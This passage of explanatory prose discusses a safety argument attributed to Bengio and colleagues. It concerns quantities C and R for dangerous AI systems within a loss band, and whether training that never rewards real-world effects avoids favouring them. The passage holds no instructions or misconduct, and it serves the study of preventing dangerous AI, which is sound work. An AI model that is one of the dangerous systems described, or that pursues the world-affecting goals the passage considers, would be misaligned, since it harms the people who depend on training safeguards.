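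Bengio and colleagues expect C to stay small because their training never rewards a system for its answers' effects on the world. Training would then not directly favor the dangerous systems in a band, though it could still favor them by accident. They acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could train many systems and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many of them, but it could not prove the claim.
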